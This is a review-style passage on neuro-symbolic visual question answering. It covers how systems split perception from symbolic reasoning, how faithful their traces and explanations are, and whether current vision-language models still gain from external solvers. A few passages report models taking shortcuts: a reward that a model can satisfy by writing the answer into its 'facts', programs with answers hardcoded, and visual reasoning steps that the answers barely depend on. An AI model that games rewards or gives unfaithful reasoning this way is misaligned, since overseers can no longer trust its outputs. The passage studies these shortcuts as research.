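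Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested NePTune on photographs, though not on GQA, by having it locate the object that a phrase describes. They used phrases chosen so that word order matters. The VLM InternVL2.5 scored 76.13% on its own. NePTune, using the same VLM to judge concepts, scored 71.57%, or 78.08% with an extra verification step. With Qwen2-VL as the VLM, NePTune scored 80.93% even with verification, no better than the 81.07% that Qwen2-VL scored alone.

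The difference was far larger on images from a video game, where InternVL2.5 scored 6.95% alone and 69.69% within NePTune. The low score suggests that the VLM had trouble giving the coordinates of objects in these images, though it evidently recognised much of what was in them when used within NePTune. The split helped by giving the VLM an easier kind of question.

Models still get some of those easier questions wrong. When Kamali and Kordjamshidi tested single yes-or-no questions about photographs, InternVL2.5 had an overall F1 score of about 90%, with 93% for spatial relations but only 82% for kinds of object and for other relations. These errors compound when a program needs several judgements.

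### Strict and loose interfaces

The systems in this section differ mainly in what information they pass from vision to reasoning. GS-VQA is the strictest, since its rules receive only named facts. If those facts and the program are correct, so is the answer, but the rules can't use anything the facts leave out. VisProg and ViperGPT let the program query the image at any time. Their guarantee is weaker because the answer is only sure to be correct if the program is right and every call returns the right result.

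That guarantee is more useful when each call has less to do. Exact code can count the boxes the detector returned, and a person can check the answer to a small question such as "What colour is the mug?" But a program can also pass the entire original question to the VQA model in a single call. The guarantee is then useless, because it means only that the answer is right if the VQA model is right.

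On CLEVR, NePTune's fixed formulas helped with some operations and hurt others. NePTune answered 87.10% of counting questions correctly, compared with 74.60% for InternVL2.5 alone. On questions that compare two objects' attributes, it scored 91.94%, compared with 98.61% for InternVL2.5. The VLM was already good at comparing attributes directly, so dividing that task into separate judgements lowered accuracy. Designers can use such tests to decide which steps to leave to the VLM.

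A looser language can also make programs easier to generate. With GPT-4o writing them, 98.66% of NePTune's Python programs for the phrase-locating test ran without an error, compared with 23.02% for NAVER, which uses the stricter logic language ProbLog. Using Python doesn't guarantee this, since only 48.67% of ViperGPT's programs ran. A program that runs can still be wrong. Newer models also handle logic languages much better, so the advantage of looser languages is probably shrinking.

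Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, try a compromise called VisKG. They train a VLM to write down the facts relevant to a question as short phrases, each linking two things by a relation. The same VLM then has to answer from those phrases alone, without the picture. If its answer is correct, it earns one point plus a bonus of

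1 / (1 + λL)

where L is the length of the phrases relative to the average, and λ sets how strongly length counts. Training thus rewards phrases that are sufficient for the question but leave out everything else. On science, mathematics and general visual questions, VisKG did about as well as or better than the methods it was compared with, and its phrases were shorter than full image descriptions.

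This tests directly for the problem with the two benches, because a description that omits the bench's age will often lead to a wrong answer and lose the reward. The phrases can use any words, but a VLM does the reasoning, so its answer is not guaranteed to follow from them. The reward also allows a shortcut, because the shortest sufficient description for "Is the bench old?" is "bench is old", which already contains the answer. If the VLM learns to write that, it has answered the question while looking at the picture, and the second stage only repeats the answer.

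## Are split systems easier to understand and correct?

Yi and colleagues describe NS-VQA's reasoning as fully transparent, and in 2026 Eiter, Higuera Ruiz and Oetsch still named interpretability as a clear advantage of logic-based systems over end-to-end models. "Interpretable" covers several claims, and the design of these systems guarantees only one of them. In the table, "trace" means the program and the output of every step.

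| Claim | Status for a split system with fixed rules |
|---|---|
| The trace shows the computation that produced the answer | true by construction, from the scene table onwards |
| A person can follow the trace | needs tests with people |
| A person can use the trace to catch or fix errors | needs tests with people |
| The system explains its perceptual judgements | false, since the trace records labels but not the reasons for them |

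### Faithful traces and correct programs

Fixed code runs every step of an NS-VQA program, so anyone with the trace can redo the calculation by hand and get the same answer. The exception is when a program fails with a type mismatch, because NS-VQA then picks an answer at random.

A trace can accurately show the steps a system ran even when the program was wrong for the question. Yi and colleagues therefore measured how often each system recovered the true program behind a CLEVR question. NS-VQA recovered it for 88% of questions after pretraining on 500 annotated programs, and for almost all questions after pretraining on 9,000. IEP, the rival system with learned modules, recovered it for only about half of the questions with 9,000 annotated programs.

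With that many programs, IEP answered 88.6% of the questions correctly. Even if every correct program led to a correct answer, IEP must have reached the right answer with a wrong program on nearly 40% of all questions. Yi and colleagues show examples in which IEP's program is long and wrong but still produces the right answer. Someone who read such a program to learn how the question was solved would be misled.

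Programs written by language models can also give the right answer for the wrong reasons. For example, a program for "Is there a red car to the left of the bus?" might only check for a red car, which is enough to answer correctly for many pictures. *ViUniT* (Panagopoulou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that 33% of programs that answer correctly are wrong, based on people checking 100 programs that CodeLlama-7B, a small open model, wrote for GQA questions. About 23 of the 100 needed substantial rewriting.

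Their remedy is to test each program on new pictures. A language model describes the pictures and gives the expected answer for each, and an image generator draws them. For the question about the car, a useful test would show a red car to the right of the bus, where the answer should be "no". Panagopoulou and colleagues report that these tests reduced the number of programs that were right for the wrong reasons by 40%. The system can also decline to answer when a program does badly on its tests. In the best case, only 2% of the programs that passed then gave a wrong answer.

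To predict the answer, a person needs to see what each step returned as well as the program itself. *CobraVPS* (Chen, 2025) shows that logically correct code can still produce a wrong answer.

### Do learned modules do what their labels say?

A neural module network also has a readable program, but it learns its operations, so the step "find dogs" may select something else. Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues tested this in *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (2020), using NLVR2, where a model sees two photographs and decides whether a sentence about them is true. They supplied the correct programs, so any fault had to be in the modules. For 536 examples, experts drew boxes around the objects each step should select, and the team compared these with the boxes the modules chose.

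To check the sentence "All the dogs are black", the program counts the dogs, counts the black dogs and tests whether the two numbers are equal. A basic module network correctly answered "false", but its "find dogs" step had missed one of the dogs. That step was doing part of the filtering meant for the "filter black" step.

The table gives accuracy and a faithfulness score, which is the average F1 score for the chosen boxes. The versions differ mainly in how they count.

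| Model | Accuracy | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| LXMERT, without modules | 71.7% | – |
| Flexible counting network | 71.2% | 0.11 |
| Counting by adding up probabilities | 68.4% | 0.28 |
| Small counting network that can't see the image | 69.6% | 0.28 |
| The same, with pretrained modules | 69.6% | 0.36 |
| The same, with pretrained modules and isolated words | 68.7% | 0.47 |
| Best possible score with the available boxes | – | 0.89 |

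The flexible counting network had access to image features, so it could do the finding and filtering itself. In one example, the "find" step gave meaningless probabilities for most of the boxes, yet the final count of three was correct. Simpler counting modules depend on the earlier steps to select the right objects, so training pushes those steps to find and filter correctly.

Pretraining the "find" and "filter" modules on labelled objects from GQA also helped, as did giving each module only its own words from the sentence. In a normal language network, the vector for "car" in "red car" also contains information about "red", so "find car" can learn to find only red cars.

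Even the best version reached only about half of the possible score. Faithfulness was 0.71 for finding dogs but 0.05 for finding safety pins, which are much rarer in the data. On NLVR2, more faithful models didn't generalize better to new kinds of programs, and the least faithful one tended to do best. But in a similar test on questions about text, training the modules directly raised the F1 score for answers from 32.3 to 78.3. Given these mixed results, faithfulness and robustness need to be tested separately.

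The neural modules that VisProg and ViperGPT call can behave differently from what their names suggest. Fixed code avoids this problem for the operations it carries out.

### Proofs of an answer

With a logic solver, a system can justify an answer by listing the facts and rules it follows from. *Explainable Answer-set Programming* (2023) reviews several methods for this. Some explain why a fact is in an answer set, and some can also explain why a fact is missing. VQA needs both kinds of explanation, because answering "no" to "Is there a red object?" depends on the list of objects containing no red one.

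GS-VQA, the system for photographs that reads the question first, uses a tool called xclingo to produce its explanations. The designer attaches an English template to each rule, and the tool fills in the details and prints the derivation as a tree. For the earlier question about what a person is in front of, where GQA accepts "sky" but not "glove", the tree that Eiter and colleagues show for "glove" reads, in plainer words:

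- The answer is "glove" because object 0 is a glove.
  - Object 0 is relevant because object 1 is in front of it.
    - Object 1 is relevant because it is a person.

The tree for "sky" is the same except that object 12, the sky, replaces object 0. Eiter and colleagues remove the "glove" answer by adding a constraint that requires "sky". This requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it corrects one case without improving the system. A lasting fix would need a general rule, such as one that prefers the background when someone asks what a person is in front of.

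Eiter and colleagues also use GS-VQA to explain answers from more opaque models by inserting those answers into the logic. Such an explanation can show that an answer fits GS-VQA's scene graph, but it gives no evidence of how the other model reached that answer.

### Why this answer and not another?

People often want an explanation because they expected a different answer. A contrastive explanation addresses this directly by giving the smallest change to the scene that would produce the expected answer. Eiter, Geibinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Logic-based Approach to Contrastive Explainability for Neurosymbolic Visual Question Answering*, define it as follows. Let M(Q, S) be the system's answer to question Q for scene table S, and let F be the answer the user expected. The explanation is a table E for which

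M(Q, E) = F

and which costs as little as possible to reach from S. The permitted changes are adding an object, removing one, changing an attribute and moving an object. The designer sets the cost of each.

Here is an invented scene with three objects, where a larger number means further to the right:

| Object | Colour | Shape | Left–right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | red | sphere | −1.0 |
| B | grey | cube | 0.5 |
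| C | blue | sphere | 1.5 |

The question is "What colour is the sphere to the left of the cube?" The system answers "red", and the user asks why the answer isn't "blue". Suppose the penalty is 3 for a move, 5 for an attribute change and 10 for a removal.

| Change | Cost | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| Move the cube to the right of C | 3 | none, because two spheres are now to its left |
| Make A blue | 5 | blue |
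| Swap the positions of A and C | 6 | blue |
| Remove A and move C to the left of the cube | 13 | blue |

No single move gives "blue", so the explanation with the lowest total weight is that A would have to be blue. If each move had a weight of only 2, swapping the spheres would take two moves with a total weight of 4, and the explanation would be about positions instead. Both explanations are true, but the designer's choice of weights determines which facts the user is shown.

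The solver finds the explanation with the same rules it uses to answer the question. Choice rules let it alter the table, a constraint requires the expected answer, and weak constraints add up the penalties for the changes. NS-VQA's Python executor only runs from table to answer, so a designer would have to write a separate search to find explanations.

Contrastive explanations can also help with debugging. Suppose that A is blue but the detector mislabelled it. Someone who knows that the answer should be "blue" can ask for the smallest change that produces it. With the original weights, the solver returns the faulty label, but if moving objects had a low enough weight, it would return their positions, which are correct. The smallest change is therefore a sensible place to start looking for an error, but it may not be the actual error.

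Another use is to check answers that nobody has labelled. The designer allows changes only to attributes with low confidence scores and checks whether another answer becomes possible. If it does, a person should inspect those attributes. This could address a weakness in the 2022 ASP pipeline, which gives an answer even when the top two labels score almost the same. Eiter and colleagues illustrate the idea with two blurred objects, one irrelevant to the question and one that could change the answer, but they don't measure how many errors it would catch.

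In a test on 5,000 questions, most explanations needed one or two changes and none needed more than five. Each explanation took 6.4 seconds on average and 323 seconds at most, which is acceptable for debugging but slow for a conversation. The researchers judged a sample of the explanations themselves and left user studies to later work.

*Why this and not that?* (Geibinger, Jaakkola and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the logic behind such questions. Its method computes causes for both the actual and the expected outcome and compares them, instead of giving only the change that would turn one into the other.

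The 2023 project also shows how a designer can extend a system's rules. The team added 20 question templates, including some about whether one object is between two others. "Between" can mean several things, so they wrote three definitions, one of which considers only left–right positions. They had to change the rules and retrain the question parser, but did not have to retrain the detector. The system scored 98.22% on the new questions, compared with 81.43% for MAC, the end-to-end model. An engineer can read and edit each definition of "between" in the rules, whereas MAC has to learn it from examples.

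### Do explanations help people?

Very few studies have tested a modular VQA system's explanations on people. The most relevant is *Explainable Neural Computation via Stack Neural Module Networks* (Hu, Andreas and colleagues, 2018), which notes that earlier papers had claimed modular networks were easier to understand but had not tested this. Hu and colleagues compared their own module network, Stack-NMN, with MAC on CLEVR. People saw the words and image regions that each system used at each step, and rated from 1 to 4 how clear the process was. In a separate task, they saw the steps but not the answer, and had to predict whether the answer was right. Half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%.

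| System | Clarity | Correct predictions | CLEVR accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack-NMN, trained with correct programs | 3.47 | 54.5% ± 6.9 | 96.5% |
| Stack-NMN, trained without programs | 3.33 | 62.5% ± 6.7 | 93.0% |
| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5% ± 6.9 | 98.9% |

People found the module network much clearer, but this hardly helped them predict its failures. The version they rated clearest had the lowest prediction score, statistically indistinguishable from guessing. Their predictions were clearly better than chance only for the version trained without programs. That version's six-point lead over MAC could be due to chance, since the margins of error imply about 200 predictions per system.

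Hu and colleagues suspect that the version trained with programs had learned to imitate the programs without really using them to find the answer. Subramanian and colleagues later found the same kind of gap between a module's label and its behaviour. A full split system might do better on this test, because its trace can't differ from its computation. However, there seems to be no comparable study of NS-VQA's traces, GS-VQA's trees or contrastive explanations.

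Studies of other kinds of explanation give mixed results. *It Takes Two to Tango* (2017) found no sign that attention maps, which highlight the image regions a VQA model relies on, helped people predict the model's behaviour. One reason may be that a model can focus on the right region and still answer wrongly. *Generating and Evaluating Explanations of Attended and Error-Inducing Input Regions for VQA Models* (2021) added maps of the regions likely to cause errors. With helpful maps of both kinds, people's accuracy at predicting whether the model was right improved by 30%.

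*Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026) presents a system that shows the parts of a document that support its answer. In a study with 17 people and 204 examples, participants recognized 88% of the system's right answers as right and 91% of its wrong answers as wrong. From the explanations alone, they could work out the correct answer 88% of the time when the system was right and 15% of the time when it was wrong. These are good results, but the study had no task without explanations, so we can't tell how much the explanations helped.

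Explanations can also do harm. In a 136-participant study of language models, *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) found that two groups given no explanations did better than people given some common types of explanation. A survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), cites one in which explanations made people less able to spot wrong predictions. Logical proofs could have this effect too, because a valid proof based on a mislabelled object looks as convincing as one based on correct labels.

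*Self-explaining deep models with logic rule reasoning* (2022) reports that people's predictions matched a model's more closely when they saw logical rules than explanations based on linear regression. This suggests that rules are a good way to show how a model gets its result, but closer agreement with the model doesn't show that people can notice its mistakes.

The case for traces is stronger for developers. Gupta and Kembhavi used VisProg's traces to sort failures on each task by cause, and studied whether users could improve an instruction after seeing which step had failed. Wan and colleagues used a trace to find that the mistake about the plastic laptop came from the vision model's answer to a single sub-question. After they retrained the vision models, the probability of the correct answer at that step rose from 0.30 to 0.99. These examples show that experts can use traces to find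 faults, but not how much time the traces save.

Machines can also use traces. *VDebugger* (2024) trains a model to find and correct errors in visual programs from a record of what happened as they ran. The model works only with text, so it can't compare a step's output with the picture. It also shows where an error is without explaining it in detail.

### What a trace leaves out

A person can check a split system's labels against the picture without knowing how the detector works. A trace may record that object 2 is a red cylinder, for example, and the person can look at the object to see whether that is right. But the trace doesn't show why the network chose the label, which matters when someone wants to prevent an error from happening again. When NS-VQA failed on shapes in unfamiliar colours, a trace could show the wrong shape labels, but Yi and colleagues still had to discover that the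 network was inferring shape from colour.

The names of concepts can also mislead. If a reasoning shortcut has made the symbol "red light" respond to pedestrians, a proof can be valid at every step while its plain-English version is false. Marconato and colleagues point out that this undermines formal verification. Proving that a car always stops when "pedestrian" is true is of little use if that symbol doesn't respond to pedestrians. Showing the image region next to each label would let people check what the symbol refers to.

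Length is another problem. A trace for a crowded photograph may list dozens of objects at each step, and few people will read it all. Contrastive explanations are shorter. In one example from Eiter and colleagues, the question is about the size of a cylinder to the left of a brown metal object, which is to the left of a big sphere. The system answers "small", and a full explanation covers all three objects. If the user expected "large", the contrastive explanation mentions only the cylinder, whose size would have to change to give that answer. But if the system had picked the wrong brown object, this short explanation might not reveal it. A good interface could show the contrastive explanation first and keep the full trace available.

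### Comparison with a VLM's written reasoning

A vision-language model can also write out its reasoning in ordinary language, with no fixed vocabulary, which may be easier to read than a program trace. However, the same network produces both the reasoning and the answer, and nothing guarantees that the answer depends on what the text describes.

Researchers can test this dependence by altering the reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking* (2025) applies this test to models that combine written and visual steps. Changing the written steps altered the answers considerably, but changing the visual steps had almost no effect, so the answers depended little on the visual evidence the models presented. The paper attributes this to training that rewarded the models for including visual steps whether or not those steps were correct. A new training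 method made the visual steps more faithful.

The same test has a predictable result in a split system. If someone changes an object's label in the scene table, the executor uses the new label, and the answer changes whenever the rules make it depend on that label.

A model's written reasoning can also misdescribe the picture when its answer is right. *Journey Before Destination* (2025) checks whether each step that describes the image is accurate, and finds that this accuracy is only weakly related to whether the final answer is correct. Some answers were wrong even though every description was accurate, because the model reasoned badly from them. An exact executor rules out that kind of failure if the program is also correct.

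Difficult questions might explain some unfaithful reasoning, so *When to Call an Apple Red* (2026) uses a task without right or wrong answers. It compares the rules people and VLMs state for their own judgements with the judgements they then make. People followed their stated rules, but the VLMs did not. The paper also cites evidence from 2025 that when VLMs explain an answer, they rarely mention biasing cues in the image and mention those in the text more often.

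Written reasoning can still be useful, since the answers did depend on the written steps in the first of these tests, and people can check many of those steps against the picture. A designer can make the answer depend more on the written steps by hiding the picture from the stage that produces the answer, as VisKG does by giving that stage short phrases instead. The answer must then come from the phrases or from the model's general expectations, and deleting a phrase would help to show which.

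## Do today's vision-language models still gain from an external solver?

The most serious objection to separating neural perception from symbolic solving is that end-to-end models keep catching up. Researchers added program executors because networks counted and compared unreliably, and that reason weakens as networks improve. If the objection is right, the gain from a solver should shrink until the solver only adds computation and new ways to fail. The results so far are mixed. InternVL1.5 lost about seven points on GQA inside a VisProg program, although older VQA models had gained from one. But larger VLMs were no better than small ones at giving the XOR of five digits directly.

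### How the gap closed on CLEVR and CLEVRER

On CLEVR, the gap between neuro-symbolic and end-to-end systems was small from the start. Yi and colleagues' neuro-symbolic system scored 99.8% in 2018, less than a point ahead of MAC. By 2021 the end-to-end mDETR had reached 99.7%, and the newer neuro-symbolic system in *NeSyCoCo* (2024) only matched that score.

CLEVRER, a dataset of videos of colliding objects, was a harder test. Its questions ask what happened (descriptive), why it happened (explanatory), what will happen next (predictive), and what would have happened if, say, the cylinder had been absent (counterfactual). NS-DR is a split system like NS-VQA, with a hand-written logic engine as its executor and an added network that predicts how the objects move. It did far better than a version of MAC with added object information, especially on explanatory questions, and for a while this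 was strong evidence for the split design.

In *Attention over learned object embeddings enables complex visual reasoning*, Ding, Hill and colleagues (2020) replaced the engine with a general network called Aloe. One part of Aloe learns without labels to divide each frame into objects, and turns each object into a vector. A transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, takes the vectors from all the frames and the words of the question, and outputs an answer. During training, the researchers also hide some of the object vectors and have the transformer reconstruct them, which encourages it to learn how objects move.

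| System | Logic engine | Descriptive | Explanatory | Predictive | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAC with object information | no | 86.4% | 22.3% | 42.9% | 25.1% |
| NS-DR | yes | 88.1% | 79.6% | 68.7% | 42.2% |
| DCL, a later split system | yes | 90.7% | 82.8% | 82.0% | 46.5% |
| Aloe | no | 94.0% | 96.0% | 87.5% | 75.6% |
| Aloe with image-grid features instead of objects | no | 74.9% | 66.1% | 58.3% | 32.4% |

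Aloe scored higher on every kind of question, and by almost 30 points on counterfactual ones. It also needed less annotation, because its only labels were the answers, while NS-DR trained on labelled objects and correct programs. Aloe roughly matched the earlier systems with 50% to 60% of the training data.

NS-DR's weakness on counterfactual questions probably came from its simulation of events rather than its logic. To predict what would have happened without a particular object, such as a cylinder, a system has to simulate collisions that never took place, and NS-DR uses a neural network for this.

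The last row of the table shows that without object vectors, Aloe's counterfactual accuracy fell from 75.6% to 32.4%, below NS-DR's. So Aloe made symbols and rules unnecessary on CLEVRER, but it still depended on dividing the scene into objects, which is half of what a split system does. Ding and colleagues also acknowledge that neuro-symbolic models are often easier to interpret and can generalize well to parts of a task. Their tests used only synthetic scenes.

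Aloe was also easier to move to new tasks. The same design worked unchanged on an object-tracking dataset and on ACRE, which tests reasoning about causes. On ACRE it scored about 94%, compared with 67% for the best neuro-symbolic system. NS-DR's engine has the rules of CLEVRER built in, so it would need rewriting for each of these tasks.

Current VLMs have continued the trend on some spatial questions. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra, with no 3D input or geometric module, correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations, such as which object is closer, and 85.6% of questions that depend on a distance threshold. People scored 87.2% and 71.3%, though on different subsets of the questions.

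### One program for each kind of task

The best recent evidence against the objection comes from Liu, Jin and Li (2026), in *VisualCoding*. Their method has a language model write a program for each family of similar tasks, such as jigsaws or mazes, and then keeps that program fixed:

1. Gemini 3.1 Pro gets labelled examples from the family and writes a program, using 30 ready-made image functions and ordinary Python.
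2. The method runs the program on all the examples and reports which answers were wrong, along with error messages and intermediate measurements. Gemini revises the program and tries again.
3. The method fits a scope rule, a condition on the program's own measurements that indicates when to trust its answer. Under the stricter of two standards, at least 95% of the training answers that the rule accepts must be right.
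4. For a new picture, the program runs first. If its answer passes the scope rule, that is the final answer. Otherwise, the VLM answers the question itself.

If no program is good enough, the VLM gets written advice that another model has distilled from earlier attempts.

The jigsaw program compares colours along the edges of the pieces, assembles many complete layouts and keeps the one whose edges match best. The first version solved 35 of the 40 training puzzles. A later revision solved only 18, so the method discarded it, and the final version solved 39. The program then solved 76 of 80 new puzzles, while Gemini 3.1 Pro with ordinary coding and image tools solved 4.

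Liu and colleagues tested four models on 2,960 questions from 69 families in four benchmarks. The table gives the average accuracy over the benchmarks. The last column is the gain divided by the model's original error rate.

| Model | With ordinary tools | With VisualCoding | Gain in points | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 34.7% | 63.7% | 29.0 | 44% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 43.4% | 68.6% | 25.1 | 44% |
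| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 60.7% | 71.7% | 10.9 | 28% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.8% | 76.1% | 9.3 | 28% |

XSkill, the best of the other methods they tried, reached 71.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53.8% with Flash-Lite.

The stronger models still gained, but less, as the objection predicts. The method uses a program with either Gemini model only if the program beats that model on training examples. Programs passed this check for 40 of the 69 families with Flash-Lite, but for only 27 with the stronger Pro.

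VisualCoding helped Gemini 3.1 Pro mostly on jigsaws in TIR-Bench, a benchmark of 746 questions that require working with an image. It gave a net gain of 100 correct answers, 72 of them on jigsaws. Across the other 11 question families, accuracy rose only from 69.8% to 74.0%. Programs supplied answers in just five of the 12 families, which did not include visual search.

The scope rule doesn't always prevent harm either. In one puzzle family from MIRA, another of the benchmarks, a program took over all 17 questions and correct answers fell from 9 to 4. MIRA has about nine training examples per family, so a bad program can easily do well on them by luck.

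VisualCoding also requires the family of each question to be known, and it used 1,474 labelled examples, about 21 per family. Both requirements are realistic for a factory that inspects the same part every day, but not for a blind person who photographs a kitchen and asks what is burning.

These results may also overstate what the best models would gain from a solver. Liu and colleagues ran Gemini 3.1 Pro at a low reasoning setting and switched reasoning off for Flash-Lite and DeepSeek. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with Google's Gemini 4 models or OpenAI's GPT-6 models, which have come out since.

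### Who gives the final answer?

A program can compute the right result and the user can still get a wrong answer, if a VLM stands between them. Liu and colleagues measured this by keeping the programs the same and changing how Gemini 3.1 Pro received them:

| What the model gets | TIR-Bench | MIRA |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tools only | 62.9% | 37.2% |
| A written description of the program's procedure | 69.4% | 44.4% |
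| The program as code that it can call | 73.2% | 44.9% |
| The program's result, which it uses to answer | 75.5% | 45.5% |
| Nothing, because the program's answer is final | 76.3% | 47.1% |

A model given the written description of what to do has to write the code again for each picture. This worked badly on jigsaws, where accuracy was 33.8% with the description, 72.5% when the model could call the code, and 95.0% when the program's answer was taken as final.

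A model that is given callable code can still answer without running it. One MIRA task asks for the time on a mirrored clock. Gemini called the program for only 10% of these questions and got 70% of them right, although the program alone got all of them right.

The fourth version isolates the last step by giving the model the computed result. On the 268 TIR-Bench questions where a program produced an answer, Gemini changed 10 correct results into wrong answers and corrected 4 wrong ones, a difference small enough that it could be chance. On MIRA, it made 7 correct results wrong and corrected 1. The combined difference, 17 against 5, is unlikely to be chance. Letting the model revise the results did more harm than good here, so a designer with a reliable program should use the program's answer directly.

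Retrying the model would not have been a substitute for the programs. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed all four recorded attempts on 194 TIR-Bench questions. Programs answered 88 of these in the model's place and got 81 right, although 69 of the 81 were jigsaw puzzles.

### Deciding when to write a program

PIPS, the method in *Once Upon an Input* (Stein, Velingker and colleagues, 2025), does not need known families. For each question, the model writes a new program only if one seems likely to help.

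The model first rates the question on ten criteria, such as how easily it could formalise the problem and how likely the code is to run. A small classifier uses these ratings to choose between writing a program and reasoning in words. If it chooses a program, the model lists the relevant objects and relations as structured data, then writes code that takes this list as input. The work is divided as in NS-VQA, except that the model invents a new format for the scene table each time. An evaluator checks the code for faults and sends it back for revision if it finds any.

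When Stein and colleagues simply asked Gemini 2.0 Flash to solve problems by writing Python, more than half of its programs for algorithmic tasks had the answer written into them. In a CLEVR example, the question was how many large things are in front of the cyan object and behind the brown ball. The model reasoned in the program's comments, set two variables to 2 and 1, and had Python add them. The program output 3, but the right answer was 1. Python does almost none of the reasoning in such programs, even though they look like split systems. PIPS reduced the number of these programs by up to 76%.

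Stein and colleagues compared PIPS with this simpler method on 30 tasks. They used the harmonic mean, which gives the most weight to the tasks where a model does worst. PIPS scored 8.6 points higher with Gemini 2.0 Flash and 5.7 points higher with o4-mini, but only 0.8 points higher with GPT-4.1-mini. Only two of the tasks involve images, so this is weak evidence about visual questions, and all three models are old.

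Choosing between code and words was difficult. On 24.8% of the questions, one approach was right and the other wrong. Gemini 2.0 Flash chose correctly in 65.3% of these cases, so it made the wrong choice on about one question in 12 overall. Even so, on a set of hard text tasks, choosing between the two approaches scored 20.8%, compared with 18.3% for always writing a program.

PIPS also can't guarantee that the list of objects is right. Its evaluator can catch code that crashes or returns the wrong type, but an object the model overlooked usually causes neither problem.

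### Better inputs instead of better reasoning

Janjua, Silva and colleagues (2026) reverse the usual division of labour in *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues*. Their method, *Perception Programs*, leaves the reasoning to the VLM and handles part of the perception outside it. Specialised vision tools estimate depth, track motion between two pictures or detect objects, and fixed code converts their output into short structured text. For depth, the code divides the picture into a grid and lists each cell's location and its nearest and farthest points, plus relations such as "in front of" between neighbouring cells.

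They tested this on six perception tasks from the BLINK benchmark, including a harder version of its depth task. Each model answered in three conditions: with the picture alone, with the tool's output as an extra image, and with the same output as text.

| Task | GPT-5 Mini: picture only | + tool image | + tool text | Gemini 2.5 Pro: picture only | + tool image | + tool text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
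| Direction of camera movement | 41.35% | 45.11% | 86.47% | 48.12% | 33.83% | 63.91% |
| Relative depth | 52.42% | 65.05% | 81.45% | 57.79% | 61.83% | 77.68% |
| Matching points in two views | 76.74% | 75.58% | 94.19% | 91.86% | 91.86% | 96.51% |
| Missing jigsaw piece | 76.00% | 66.00% | 91.33% | 78.00% | 88.00% | 96.67% |
| Locating objects | 58.20% | 59.02% | 93.44% | 70.49% | 57.38% | 77.05% |
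| Matching similar parts | 53.24% | 53.24% | 64.03% | 64.03% | 66.19% | 74.10% |

Images from the tools hardly helped on average and sometimes made the models worse, but text from the same tools helped both models on all six tasks. In a separate test, Janjua and colleagues gave GPT-5 Mini a depth map and asked it to write out the depth of each cell. It got the order roughly right on a 3 × 3 grid, but on finer grids its order was almost unrelated to the real one, even though the map contained the information.

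Some of the texts nearly contain the answer. For camera movement, the code labels every cell "left" or "right", and the model mostly has to find the more common word. For the jigsaw piece, the model gets similarity scores for two candidates. The experiment therefore doesn't show that these models reason well over complex scenes. Janjua and colleagues also chose the right tool for each task in advance, and any mistake the tool makes passes into the text.

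The result is still a problem for the catching-up objection. InternVL3.5, with 4 billion parameters, scored 94.73% on camera movement when given the text, one example and some extra instructions, about twice what the much larger Gemini 2.5 Pro scored from the pictures alone.

### The most a solver can add

How much a solver can still help depends on why models fail. Kelly and colleagues traced 73% of wrong answers in their test of easy questions to visual perception. The largest causes were misjudging a position, direction or path (31% of all wrong answers) and miscounting objects (23%). An AI judge assigned these causes, and a second judge from another company put the perceptual share at 72%.

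More reasoning did little to reduce such errors. Kelly and colleagues ran Gemini 4 Carbon at low and high reasoning effort and measured its consistency, crediting a question only if the model answered each of four variants correctly four times. Going from high to low effort reduced the score from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and algorithmic questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision questions.

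This puts a limit on what a solver can add. Let e be the share of questions a model gets wrong, and p the share of those errors that come from misreading the picture. If a perfect solver works from the model's own reading of the picture, it can remove only the other errors, so

gain ≤ (1 − p) × e

The table applies this to four models from the test by Kelly and colleagues, using p = 0.73 for each. The real share probably differs between models, and the pooled figure gives more weight to weak models because they make more errors.

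| Model | Wrong answers | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 0.6 points |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 4.4% | 1.2 points |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 5.9% | 1.6 points |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.2% | 8.4 points |

The actual gain would be smaller. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model misread the question, either solving a familiar version of a puzzle or accepting a false premise. A parser that made the same mistake would give the solver the wrong program. Translating questions into programs also causes other errors.

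The limit may be too low, because Kelly and colleagues class miscounting as perceptual. A model that answers five instead of six may have detected all six objects but counted them wrongly, which exact code would fix. If every miscount were of this kind, a solver could address up to 50% of the errors instead of 27%, and Gemini 4 Carbon could gain at most 2.2 points.

About 46% of the failures in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* were not perceptual, but most of these involved matters such as a person's intentions or what will happen next, which a solver can infer only if someone has written rules for them. Without such rules, the 5% that were errors of abstract reasoning are a more realistic limit on what a solver could fix.

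A one-point gain may also matter more than it seems. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points less accurate than GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts, but 29.4 points behind on the strict consistency measure. Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the models' failures on that measure to questions a model got right on some attempts and wrong on others. A fixed program could remove some of this variation.

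The limit also doesn't apply to methods that change the visual information a system reasons from. *Perception Programs* replace the model's reading of a depth map with a tool's. VisualCoding's jigsaw program measures the edges of the pieces itself, so it does much more than an external solver in the narrow sense. Even the 2022 ASP pipeline could correct a detector's label when the question ruled it out. For the strongest models, outside help with perception could therefore improve accuracy more than outside help with logic.

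That room may also shrink, as FlowBench suggests, but some remains. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), a test of visual perception, eight models all failed the same 461 of the 2,876 items in each of three runs. GPT-6 Astra, which was added to the test later, ranked first outright in 11 of the 21 abilities but trailed another model on recognising colours.

### Cost and speed

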